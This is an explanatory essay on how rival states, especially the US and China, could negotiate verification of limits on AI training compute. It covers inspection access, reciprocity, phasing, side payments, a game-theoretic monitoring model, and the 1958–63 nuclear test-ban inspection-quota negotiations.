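# Trading verification access for concessions: reciprocity, phasing and side payments in agreements between rival AI powers

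## Why rivals ask for different amounts of inspection

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as cooperation between potential enemies. Rival states agree to limit something that endangers them both, and verification is how one checks that the other is complying. Verification is hard to negotiate because an inspection that reassures one side exposes things the other wants to keep secret. An inspection's intrusiveness is how much it exposes, including things the agreement does not limit.

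*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to inspectors on Soviet soil hindered arms agreements during the Cold War. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many inspections a full ban on nuclear tests should allow. After they signed treaties in the early 1970s, each side checked the other with its own satellites, seismographs and spies. An agreement between the United States and China to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same difficulty, and AI is easier to hide than a missile silo.

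### What a limit on AI might say

The most concrete proposals cap training, the process that produces an AI model. During training, specialised chips adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up the model. Researchers measure this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and call the chips and data centres that do it "compute". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This cap is severe, because by the paper's figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Other proposals would allow far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals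 that include an outright ban, with thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

A limit can also be a pause on stronger models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines the AI Futures Project's "Plan A" scenario, in which the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, stop frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres throughout. Countries could also agree on milder rules, such as requiring a model to be tested for dangerous abilities before it is widely used.

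Each side would want any of these checked, because restraint by one side alone can leave it worse off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction unless its developers secured it. A state that alone takes that care still faces the danger from everyone else's systems, and it has weakened its own industry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical paper on monitoring AI data centres, quotes US Vice President Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous development and said that he did not know, since China might carry on. In Gan's model both countries gain from a joint pause, but each is still tempted to advance in secret. A secret or sudden violation meant to gain a lead before the other side can respond is called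 a breakout.

### Kinds of access, from the least intrusive to the most

Baker and colleagues split the checking into confirming that a state's declared compute is following the rules and confirming that the state has no undeclared compute. The kinds of access below differ in which of these tasks they help with and in how much they expose.

Satellites require the least access because a state can use them without anyone's permission. Together with sensors and signals intelligence, they make up a state's national technical means, which *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates from methods that need the suspected state's approval. Satellites are good at finding large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of compute) draws about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the cooling towers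 it needs look out of place on such a small building. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. In the one test Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than this open research, but a state that tries to hide a site might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

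Satellites can show where a data centre is, how big it is and how fast it is growing, but not what its chips are computing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the naval agreements of the early twentieth century, which needed no inspectors because no navy could hide a shipbuilding programme. They doubt that even spying and hacking would let a state reliably and continuously monitor all the computing in a rival's data centres.

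Counting a rival's chips requires some cooperation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which each country reports where its AI chips are, keeps a register of them, and lets inspectors confirm a random sample. This shows how much compute a rival has and whether any has gone missing but, like a satellite image, it doesn't show what the chips are used for. Some of the counting can be done from public information. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. That would still leave a lot of room to break a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored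 site. A full register would close much of the gap, but it would also give the rival a map of the country's computing power, which could serve as a target list.

Inspectors who visit declared data centres can check the chip count on the spot and install cameras to make sure that chips are not removed. With more access, they can re-run a sample of the jobs in the operator's records and see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often substitute for unfinished monitoring technology, though they admit that it is politically difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site inspection as deployable today, but labour-intensive and not continuous. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses the lack of continuity by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, at least at first.

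Inspection exposes the host's secrets, including the building's layout, its security arrangements and how its chips are connected. If inspectors re-run jobs, they may also need the code and the data. The worst loss would be the model's weights, since anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Harack (2026) adds in *AI Verification* that human inspectors notice things around them and remember them afterwards, and nobody can prove that they haven't. If a data centre also serves the armed forces, checking its training runs means letting inspectors into a military site. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to build AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment now, before any treaty exists.

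A host might offer a less intrusive measure, such as a power meter. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work by power use alone if a determined state were trying to disguise it. Metering might work if inspectors also had temporary access to the code to learn what honest jobs look like, but it would then depend on a more intrusive form of inspection.

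Challenge inspections are short-notice visits meant for sites that the host never declared. They are modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives members the right to demand a prompt inspection of any facility in any member state. The host may not refuse. No member has ever used this right, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). A challenge inspection can settle whether a suspicious building is full of chips, but a negative result clears only that building. It also exposes the host far more than a routine visit does, because the inspecting side picks the place. That side could pick a command centre or a weapons laboratory with no AI in it, and the host would have to wonder whether the suspicion was sincere.

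Placing inspectors inside companies, with access to records and code, is the most intrusive form of inspection. It is useful because better methods can substitute for more chips. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run four years later would need about one eighty-first as much. The research behind such gains is easy to hide. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work with less than eight H100s' worth of compute, which he regards as effectively undetectable. He lists resident auditors, automated review of all code, records on request, interviews and monitoring software on employees' work devices as ways to police research.

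These measures would show whether a known company is doing forbidden research. They would also expose almost everything of value to the company, from its training methods to its unannounced products, along with much of its employees' correspondence. Scher's precedent for resident auditors is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The precedent is weak here because those inspectors work for the plant's own government, not for a rival. Scher says that some of his 28 mechanisms are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. A secret team in an undeclared office would escape most of them.

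A state that wants to cheat will look for the route on which it is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues conclude that the overall chance of catching it is roughly the chance on that route. Even perfect supervision of declared data centres gives little assurance if nobody is looking for undeclared ones, so a state that wants to be very sure that its rival is complying will ask for several kinds of access at once.

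### How much cheating a state will tolerate

No government can be certain that a rival is keeping an agreement. In 1988, while Congress was considering the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, US Secretary of State George Shultz told it that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he defended the treaty as verifiable enough. How much verification is enough depends on a state's tolerance of undetected cheating, which is the highest chance of an undetected violation that it will accept when it signs. A state weighs this against the detection probability, the chance that a given violation is discovered in time to matter.

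A government that tolerates less risk of missing a violation will ask for more inspection. Suppose a host has secretly emptied one in every hundred of the chip racks on its register, and inspectors open racks at random. Each rack they open has a 99% chance of being in order, so the chance that they open *n* racks and find nothing wrong is 0.99^*n*. A government that accepts a 50% chance of missing the violation needs inspectors to open 69 racks, while one that accepts only a 10% chance needs them to open 230. The second government asks for more than three times as much inspection, even though both agree on the facts and the method.

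States ask for different amounts of inspection for several reasons. A state that is only a little ahead has less time to react to a breakout. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader, and deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates for either country. The response window is the time between the start of a violation and the point at which answering it no longer helps. The shorter it is, the less a state can safely miss. A state that is surer of its own satellites and spies may ask for fewer visits, because it thinks it would detect a violation anyway. A more secretive state may settle for less checking of its rival, because it expects to have to open its own sites in return.

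### Trading access, or asking for less

When one side wants to inspect 230 racks and the other offers 69, they can bargain over the quota, the agreed number of inspections per year. They can also change the terms of access, in three main ways.

- Reciprocity means that each side grants the other the access that it receives, in equal or equivalent measure: ten American visits a year to Chinese data centres, say, for ten Chinese visits to American ones.
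- Phasing divides access and concessions into steps, each released when the previous one has been carried out: chip counts this year, and visits next year if the counts prove right.
- A side payment is something of value outside the limit itself, given in return for accepting the limit or its inspections: the United States might ease its export controls on chips for a country that opens its data centres.

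Benefit-sharing means offering access to AI or to its gains in exchange for concessions. Scher and colleagues' draft offers other countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reason to join, and it would build up to the full treaty in stages.

These trades give the host more for letting inspectors in, or give it sooner or more fairly, without changing what the inspectors see. The side that wants more inspection can instead reduce its demand, either by accepting a higher risk of being cheated or by finding a method that gives it the information it needs while revealing less. Harack describes one such method, confidential computing, in which a program that both sides have examined runs on private data and only the result comes out, though he would not rely on present versions against a determined great power. Equal access or a payment may win over a host that thinks a deal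 is lopsided, but there may be no payment large enough for a host that fears exposing its model weights or a nearby military site. In that case, only a smaller or better-designed demand will help.

Researchers disagree about how much such bargaining can achieve. Harack and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because negotiators who can adjust many things at once are more likely to find a combination that everyone can accept. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself threaten a state's security. Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring uses but omits this security risk, so it does not settle the disagreement. For a negotiator, the practical question is whether any amount of inspection would satisfy the more suspicious side and still be acceptable to the more secretive one and, if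 not, which trade or smaller demand could make that possible.

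## Work out whether any deal exists

Negotiators can spend years on the number of inspections when no number would suit both governments. The monitoring floor is the least monitoring that makes cheating unattractive to both sides. The monitoring ceiling is the most that both would accept rather than have no agreement. A deal exists only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling. In the example of the chip racks, suppose the host thinks that a rival who opened more than 100 of them would learn enough to sabotage the data centre. An agreement is then possible if the rival needs to open 69 racks, but not if it needs to open 230.

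### Why the ceiling can fall below the floor

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on arms, about $2.7 trillion in 2016, when rivals could agree on the same balance of power and save the money. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect whatever it liked. A full explanation must also cover why states refuse to allow this.

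In the model, one state might arm and another watches it. The watching state offers better terms as long as the first does not arm. The first state can stay closed, leaving its rival with only satellites and spies, or admit inspectors, who are more likely to notice a violation. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race.

An agreement with inspectors therefore has to meet two conditions. The chance of detection must be high enough that the host expects to lose by cheating, which sets a minimum level of access. The inspecting state must also prefer the agreement to using what it has learned to attack or build up its own arms, which sets a maximum. The second condition fails if what the inspecting state could gain by using that knowledge, plus what the host could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming, exceeds what the two states have to share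 at peace. No division of the benefits would then keep both in the agreement.

If inspections revealed only whether the host was complying, the model would always allow a deal, even when the host could arm quickly and its rival would be slow to respond. With perfect monitoring, a host that cheated would face the same response as it would without an agreement, so signing leaves neither side worse off and saves both the expense of arming. A deal can fail because inspections reveal more than compliance, and the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns. Coe and Vaynman add in their online appendix that, without a deal, the host stays closed only to protect its position in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which the rival already expects.

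How much the two conditions conflict depends on what the agreement limits. Verifying a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of a nuclear weapon, requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly. Verifying a ban on turning that material into weapons would require visits to many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as testing of ordinary explosives. The conflict also depends on the host country. Inspectors would learn little that rivals don't already know in a country with a free press and privately owned plants, but much more in one where the army owns the plants and the government hides the state of the economy.

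### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, trace this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own survival. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed to enter the palaces where he lived, because they were large enough to hide weapons work. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved places like these. Senior American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

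Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not armies or air forces. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, so a limit on air forces needed inspectors. Inspection could have worked, since Allied supervisors had policed German disarmament after 1919 and even the French admitted that they had succeeded. But Britain would not accept inspection at home because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and inspectors would have shown France that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was hollow. The United States similarly worried about what Japan might learn of American defences in the Philippines.

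In each of two pairs of Cold War negotiations, one condition changed between the first talks and the second. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of strategic weapons. They later agreed on a similar limit in the SALT I talks, by which time satellites had improved enough that neither side needed inspectors. The second pair concerned intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could lose at night. In the 1980–83 talks the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the 1985–87 talks the United States asked for access to only one missile factory, and its engineers devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design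 of the others. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and the two sides signed an agreement.

These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the arming the fear of exposure caused, since other obstacles may also have prevented agreement. The evidence is best where officials wrote the worry down at the time, as the British Admiralty did in 1932. It is weaker on the Soviet side, where fewer internal records are available. In the case of the missile treaty, part of what changed was the Soviet leaders' opinion of their own generals, so a sceptic could say that the politics changed first and the assessment of the risk followed.

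### What critics and later work add

John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that states negotiate for advantage as well as for disarmament and stability, and that the Nixon administration pursued several of these aims at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. If each side wants limits only on the weapons in which the other is ahead, talks can fail even without a dispute over inspection. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that wants superiority should want it at the lowest cost, so wanting superiority does not by itself rule out a deal. They give a similar answer to scholars who blame domestic politics, arguing that hawks can block a treaty because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would expose too much.

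The first answer is weaker when a government hopes for a lead that no rival could close, because it may then refuse to stop, whatever it is offered. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, doubts that hostile states will ever limit the capabilities on which their political goals depend. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, puts the question of why adversaries negotiate at all ahead of how they would prove compliance. This objection holds however good the inspections are. A state that would rather race than see both sides stop has nothing to gain from the agreement, so its ceiling is zero.

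Vaynman later refined this account in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which notes that the earlier article offered only preliminary ideas about when the conflict between transparency and security is severe. She adds three questions about the monitoring technology: whether a state can use it without the host's consent, whether the host can be sure what it collects, and whether it helps a cheater hide. She is fairly pessimistic about AI and small satellites as monitoring tools, because a host may refuse an effective instrument for fear of what else it would pick up.

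Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), examined 24 military technologies and criticised earlier work, including Coe and Vaynman's, for treating a technology as either dual-use or not. They instead compare technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how deeply each technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Where the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread, they find a "dead zone" with almost no agreements, which includes drones, cyber weapons and space weapons. Nuclear technology also has civilian uses that are hard to tell from military ones, but it is confined to relatively few places, so states could accept close inspection of it.

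Large AI data centres don't fit neatly into either group. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places them between missile silos and biological weapons. They are conspicuous industrial sites, but one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes at the same time. He also argues that better monitoring can reduce the room for a deal. Software that spots a forbidden training run in chip records may also reveal how a laboratory organises its research. A host that expects this will hand over fewer records, leaving the other side less certain and inclined to ask for more. Daley acknowledges that he assumes a deal is possible and does not show it. He thinks a deal is more likely if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent.

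### A floor and a ceiling in numbers

Gan's agreement game, which comes from a single working paper, produces a value for each limit. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, then checked Claude's output. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. A negotiator can still use the method with other numbers.

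A leading country proposes a level of monitoring, and a follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of what comes afterwards is worth 4, and the two share it equally if they both pause or both race. The probability of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

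| Outcome for one country | Payoff | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| *T*: it advances and the rival does not answer in time | 3.2 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 |
| *C*: both pause | 2.5 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 |
| *R*: both race | 1.0 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 |
| *S*: it waits while the rival advances | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and each gets a payoff of 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

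Gan measures monitoring, *m*, by the average number of findings a month that it would produce while a country was cheating. The response window, *w*, is 12 months in the example, and the chance that no finding arrives within it is e^(−*mw*). A country that escapes detection gets *T*. If its rival finds out in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both end up with *R*. Cheating does not pay if

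e^(−*mw*) × *T* + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × *R* ≤ *C*.

Subtracting *R* from both sides and taking logarithms gives the floor:

*m* ≥ ln((*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)) / *w*.

With Gan's payoffs, this is ln(2.2/1.5)/12, or 0.0319 findings a month. At that rate, inspectors would wait 31 months on average for a finding. The chance of one within the 12-month window is 32%, so a breakout would succeed 68% of the time.

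A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating because a cheat would lose more if caught than it would gain if it succeeded. A successful breakout is worth 0.7 more than the pause (3.2 against 2.5), and a detected one is worth 1.5 less (1.0 against 2.5). A 32% chance of losing 1.5 cancels out a 68% chance of gaining 0.7. Ticket inspections deter fare dodgers in the same way, because inspectors check only some passengers but the fine is much larger than the fare.

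The threat to restart deters cheating only if the rival believes it. After a violation is found, the honest country must prefer restarting, worth 1.0, to waiting, worth 0.6. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that Washington tends to overlook violations in order to keep an arms control process alive. A rival that expected this would not fear detection, so monitoring would not deter it. Extreme danger could also make the threat unbelievable. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly. If a race carries only a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth so little more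 than the race that the agreement barely justifies its monitoring.

Each country also has to want the agreement after paying for its monitoring. Gan sets the price at 27 for each unit of *m*. Since pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, neither country will pay for more than

(*C* − *R*)/η = 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month,

where η is the price. The floor of 0.0319 lies below this ceiling, so a deal exists. Both countries prefer the cheapest monitoring that deters. It costs each of them 0.86 and leaves them with 1.64, against 1.0 from racing.

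The margin is narrow. If monitoring cost twice as much, the ceiling would drop to 0.0278 and there would be no deal. There would also be no deal with a follower that has equal compute, because the 4.4-month window raises the floor to 0.087, above the ceiling. A follower that expects only 40% of the control, whether after a race or in a pause, gains less from the agreement and more from breaking it, so its floor rises to about 0.047 and its ceiling falls to 0.051, which narrows the margin. The window also shortens during a pause as chips accumulate, which raises the floor.

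A floor below the ceiling does not guarantee cooperation either. Suppose the two countries have signed at 0.0319 and one of them expects the other to cheat anyway. If it pauses, it has a 32% chance of detecting the cheating in time and getting 1.0, and a 68% chance of being left with 0.6. That averages 0.73, less than the 1.0 it would get by racing too. With or without inspectors, both countries racing is therefore an equilibrium, an outcome that neither can improve on alone. Monitoring makes it reasonable to keep the agreement only for a country that expects its rival to keep it.

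The ceiling has a bigger gap, because Gan's price leaves out lost secrets. Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, treat the budget for inspections as negligible beside the cost of arming, and exposure as what prevents agreements. In practice a host has one limit set by expense and another set by exposure, and the lower one applies. If Chinese or American officials thought that anything above 0.02 findings a month would expose their military data centres, there would be no deal, even though the arithmetic above allows one.

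### When one side accepts only a 10% chance

A government may not be willing to rely on deterrence. The floor is correct only if the rival values things as the model assumes, and a government that has misjudged its rival may find out only after the breakout has succeeded. It may therefore set a limit on the chance of an undetected success, whatever the rival's motives. Keeping that chance below β requires

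*m* ≥ ln(1/β) / *w*.

If the leader accepts no more than a 10% chance, it needs ln(10)/12, or 0.192, findings a month. That is six times the 0.0319 that deterrence requires and about 3.5 times the ceiling. Monitoring at that level would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, while pausing together would raise it by only 1.5. Both would be better off racing, so no deal exists on these terms. Splitting the difference between the two rates would not help, because the midpoint, 0.112, is still about twice the ceiling.

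The strictest demand that the example can satisfy is the ceiling of 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, a breakout would go undetected for the full 12 months 51% of the time. A government that wants a better than even chance of detecting a breakout within that period has to change something other than the number of inspections.

The 10% demand is not irrational. By the formula for the floor, 0.192 would deter a rival whose gain over the race was ten times as large from a successful breakout as from the pause. In Gan's example the ratio is about 1.5, so the leader is in effect guarding against a rival nearly seven times as tempted as the one in the model. Whether the extra protection is worthwhile depends on what the leader believes about the other government, which no measurement of chips or electricity will settle. Daley similarly argues that engineers can estimate how likely a verification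 method is to miss a violation, but politicians decide how much risk is acceptable. Opponents of a treaty can always ask for a lower figure than the one proposed.

### The moves left

The leader can change its demand by accepting a higher risk or asking for a different limit. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less to a state that already has a hundred. A broader limit is sometimes easier to check than a narrow one. If the interwar powers had banned all motor vehicles, nobody would have had to tell a military lorry from a commercial one, but the damage to their economies would have been enormous. For AI, Daley considers an agreement only to declare large training runs in advance. It would give each side warning without capping what the other builds, and he regards it as a weaker bargain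 than a cap.

A longer response window would also lower the required monitoring, because inspectors would have more time to find the violation. To meet the 10% demand with nothing else changed, the window would have to grow from 12 months to 41, longer than the 36-month pause in the example. That is out of reach with the methods Gan tests for slowing a follower down. The most effective, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader's advances, extends its catch-up time to only 14.9 months.

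Lowering the price of access would help more. Gan's price would have to fall from 27 to about 7.8 to meet the 10% demand in full. Halving the price would double the ceiling and let the leader reduce the chance of an undetected breakout to 26%. Because secrets matter as well as money, a method that reveals less may be worth more than one that only costs less. One option is an outside monitor that reports only whether the host is complying. Coe and Vaynman note that this would avoid the conflict altogether if both sides trusted the monitor, but a host might not, given that the inspection teams in Iraq were infiltrated.

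Finally, the two governments can increase what they gain by agreeing. If they also commit to the same safety research during the pause, and Gan's simulated reduction in risk applies, the value of cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6. That raises the ceiling to about 0.059 and lowers the floor to about 0.027, which makes a modest deal more secure but does little for a leader that wants 0.192. Even if the pause carried no risk of catastrophe, the gain would be 1.8, and the 10% demand requires a gain of 5.2. The rest would have to come from outside the pause, for instance a side payment, which can also move some of the gain to whichever country has less reason to sign.

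## Agree how many inspections: the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in Geneva in October 1958. Within two years they had agreed on many articles of a treaty, but they were stuck on how many suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could investigate on Soviet soil each year. In 1963 they signed a treaty that needed no inspectors, because it did not ban underground tests.

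| Date | Visits a year sought by the West | Visits a year offered by the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| 15 July 1963 | demand dropped, along with underground tests | none |

### Why a bomb test can look like an earthquake

Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the open air by its fallout. An underground explosion sends out shock waves, as an earthquake does, and readings from a distant seismograph may not be enough to tell the two apart. Alexander Akalovsky, who served on the American delegation, said in an interview for ADST, an American oral-history organisation, that on-site inspection meant the other side could send a team to the spot to see what had happened if a "wiggle on the seismograph" looked suspicious.

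In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to establish how well instruments could detect nuclear tests. According to Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the US arms control agency, they proposed a worldwide network of 160 to 170 staffed posts on land and ten on ships. The network would probably identify an explosion of one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) on the surface, in the open sea or in the lower atmosphere. It would also record 20 to 100 underground tremors a year, equivalent to five kilotons or more, that could be either earthquakes or bombs.

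American tests in Nevada that autumn showed that the estimate was too optimistic. The explosions produced weaker signals than the scientists had expected, so a bomb of a given size resembled a smaller earthquake, and smaller earthquakes are more common. The method for telling the two apart also worked less well. In January 1959 the United States estimated that the Geneva network would leave 1,500 tremors a year unidentified worldwide at five kilotons and above, and 60 at 20 kilotons and above. Better equipment, including 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, would cut those figures to 300 and 15. An American panel also suggested placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, where they would identify about 98% of tremors as small as one kiloton.

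Moscow at first refused to reopen the question. When its scientists examined the American data in December 1959, they accused the American scientists of using inferior instruments and misrepresenting the results. Their suspicion is understandable, because the new figures came from American tests a few months after both sides had accepted the old ones, and they strengthened the American case for more inspectors. The two groups nevertheless agreed on many of the improved instruments.

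### Twenty against three

Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, suggested agreeing in advance on a yearly number of inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in April 1959, and his delegate in Geneva said that Moscow would then not insist on a veto. A quota would give the Soviet Union some of the protection of a veto, because it would limit the number of inspections even though Moscow could not block a particular one. In February 1960 the Soviet Union also gave up seismic criteria that would have ruled out inspections of many suspicious tremors.

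By July 1960 the three governments had agreed to ban underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which the United States regarded as the limit of what instruments could then detect and identify. They planned a temporary halt to smaller tests but disagreed on its length. On 26 July the Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, named a quota for the first time, offering three inspections a year. He called the West's figure of 20 unrealistic and said that more than three would endanger Soviet security.

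The offer lasted 16 months. In 1961 Moscow demanded that three officials, each with a veto, replace the single administrator who was to run the control system. It then argued that inspection without general disarmament would amount to espionage, resumed testing on 1 September, and on 28 November rejected on-site inspection altogether. Its return to testing also ended a joint plan to halt small underground tests voluntarily while scientists improved the instruments, because Washington now refused any promise that Moscow could break at will.

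### The offer the Americans denied making

Khrushchev revived the idea of an inspection quota in a letter to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, which introduces the arms control volume of *Foreign Relations of the United States*, describes the letter as accepting an American "offer". The Soviet side believed that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, that two to four inspections would be enough.

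Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, denied it. By his account, Kuznetsov asked him in late October whether the United States could accept two or three, and he answered "emphatically no". When they met again, the day after the American elections, Dean explained that the West based its request on one inspection for every five tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists put the number of such tremors on their territory at no more than 60 a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and the United States would ask for up to 20 inspections if the number reached 100. Dean said the Vela programme, American research on detection, allowed a lower figure, nearer to eight or ten than to two or three. Kuznetsov replied that there could then be no agreement.

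The U.S. State Department's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 11* records the official version that William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, gave to the Geneva conference in March 1963. Dean had spoken of "a small number" of inspections on 30 October and of eight to ten on 7 November. After the second meeting, a Soviet diplomat had repeated "eight to ten" to Akalovsky, who confirmed it.

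The two American accounts agree on what Dean offered but not on what Kuznetsov said. Dean remembered Kuznetsov reading out a demand from Khrushchev for no more than two or three inspections, by invitation, in terms so hedged that it was unclear whether there was a right to inspect. Foster told the conference that on 7 November the Soviet Union still refused any inspection. If Dean was right, the figure Khrushchev later accepted as an American offer was one he had proposed himself.

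The evidence for eight to ten on 7 November is strong, because a Soviet official had checked it. The evidence for the 30 October meeting is weaker. Someone who heard "a small number" there could easily have supplied his own figure. The two men had no interpreter, and Dean said he had mentioned two as the number of inspections that would have to take place in areas with few earthquakes. Foster acknowledged that there might have been a misunderstanding and expressed regret.

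Whatever caused it, the dispute left both governments believing they had just made a concession and were owed one. Kennedy replied to Khrushchev that the United States had come down from between 12 and 20 inspections, and that he had hoped for an equivalent Soviet move up from two or three. Khrushchev thought he had already moved, from none to two or three. James Goodby, an American official who helped draft the treaties, later told ADST that the episode had "burned" him.

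### From ten to seven, and from three to none

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* records a 1963 dispute between Foster and Tsarapkin about what to settle first. The Americans wanted to know how inspections would work before fixing their number, because a quota would be worthless if inspectors could not do their job. Foster called the number "x", a small unknown that the two leaders could settle later. Tsarapkin answered that for his side there was no "x". He said the Soviets had offered two or three to help Kennedy with his difficulties at home, not as an opening bid. Tsarapkin suspected that the Americans wanted to discuss technical details to push the number up.

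Goodby's recollection suggests that the Americans hoped to do the opposite. If the Soviet side had let inspectors do whatever they wanted on each visit, he said, the administration could have gone to Congress and defended a smaller number of inspections. Moscow would not discuss how inspections would be conducted, so nobody found out to what extent better inspections could have made up for fewer of them.

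The United States lowered its demand to seven inspections in February, according to a chronology TIME magazine published that summer. Kennedy and Macmillan confirmed the movement "from about twenty down to seven" in a joint letter to Khrushchev dated 15 April, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). They wrote that the remaining difference of four "should not be impossible to resolve". They also raised an idea from neutral countries at the Geneva conference, a quota covering several years that the inspecting side could use more flexibly than an annual one.

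*Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963), a Reuters report in The Press, attached a figure to this idea. It said that the West had proposed about 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year, and that the British foreign secretary, Lord Home, was thought to be behind the proposal. The figure is a press report rather than a documented offer, since the joint letter contains no such number and the State Department said that the ambassadors who delivered it had not discussed one with Khrushchev.

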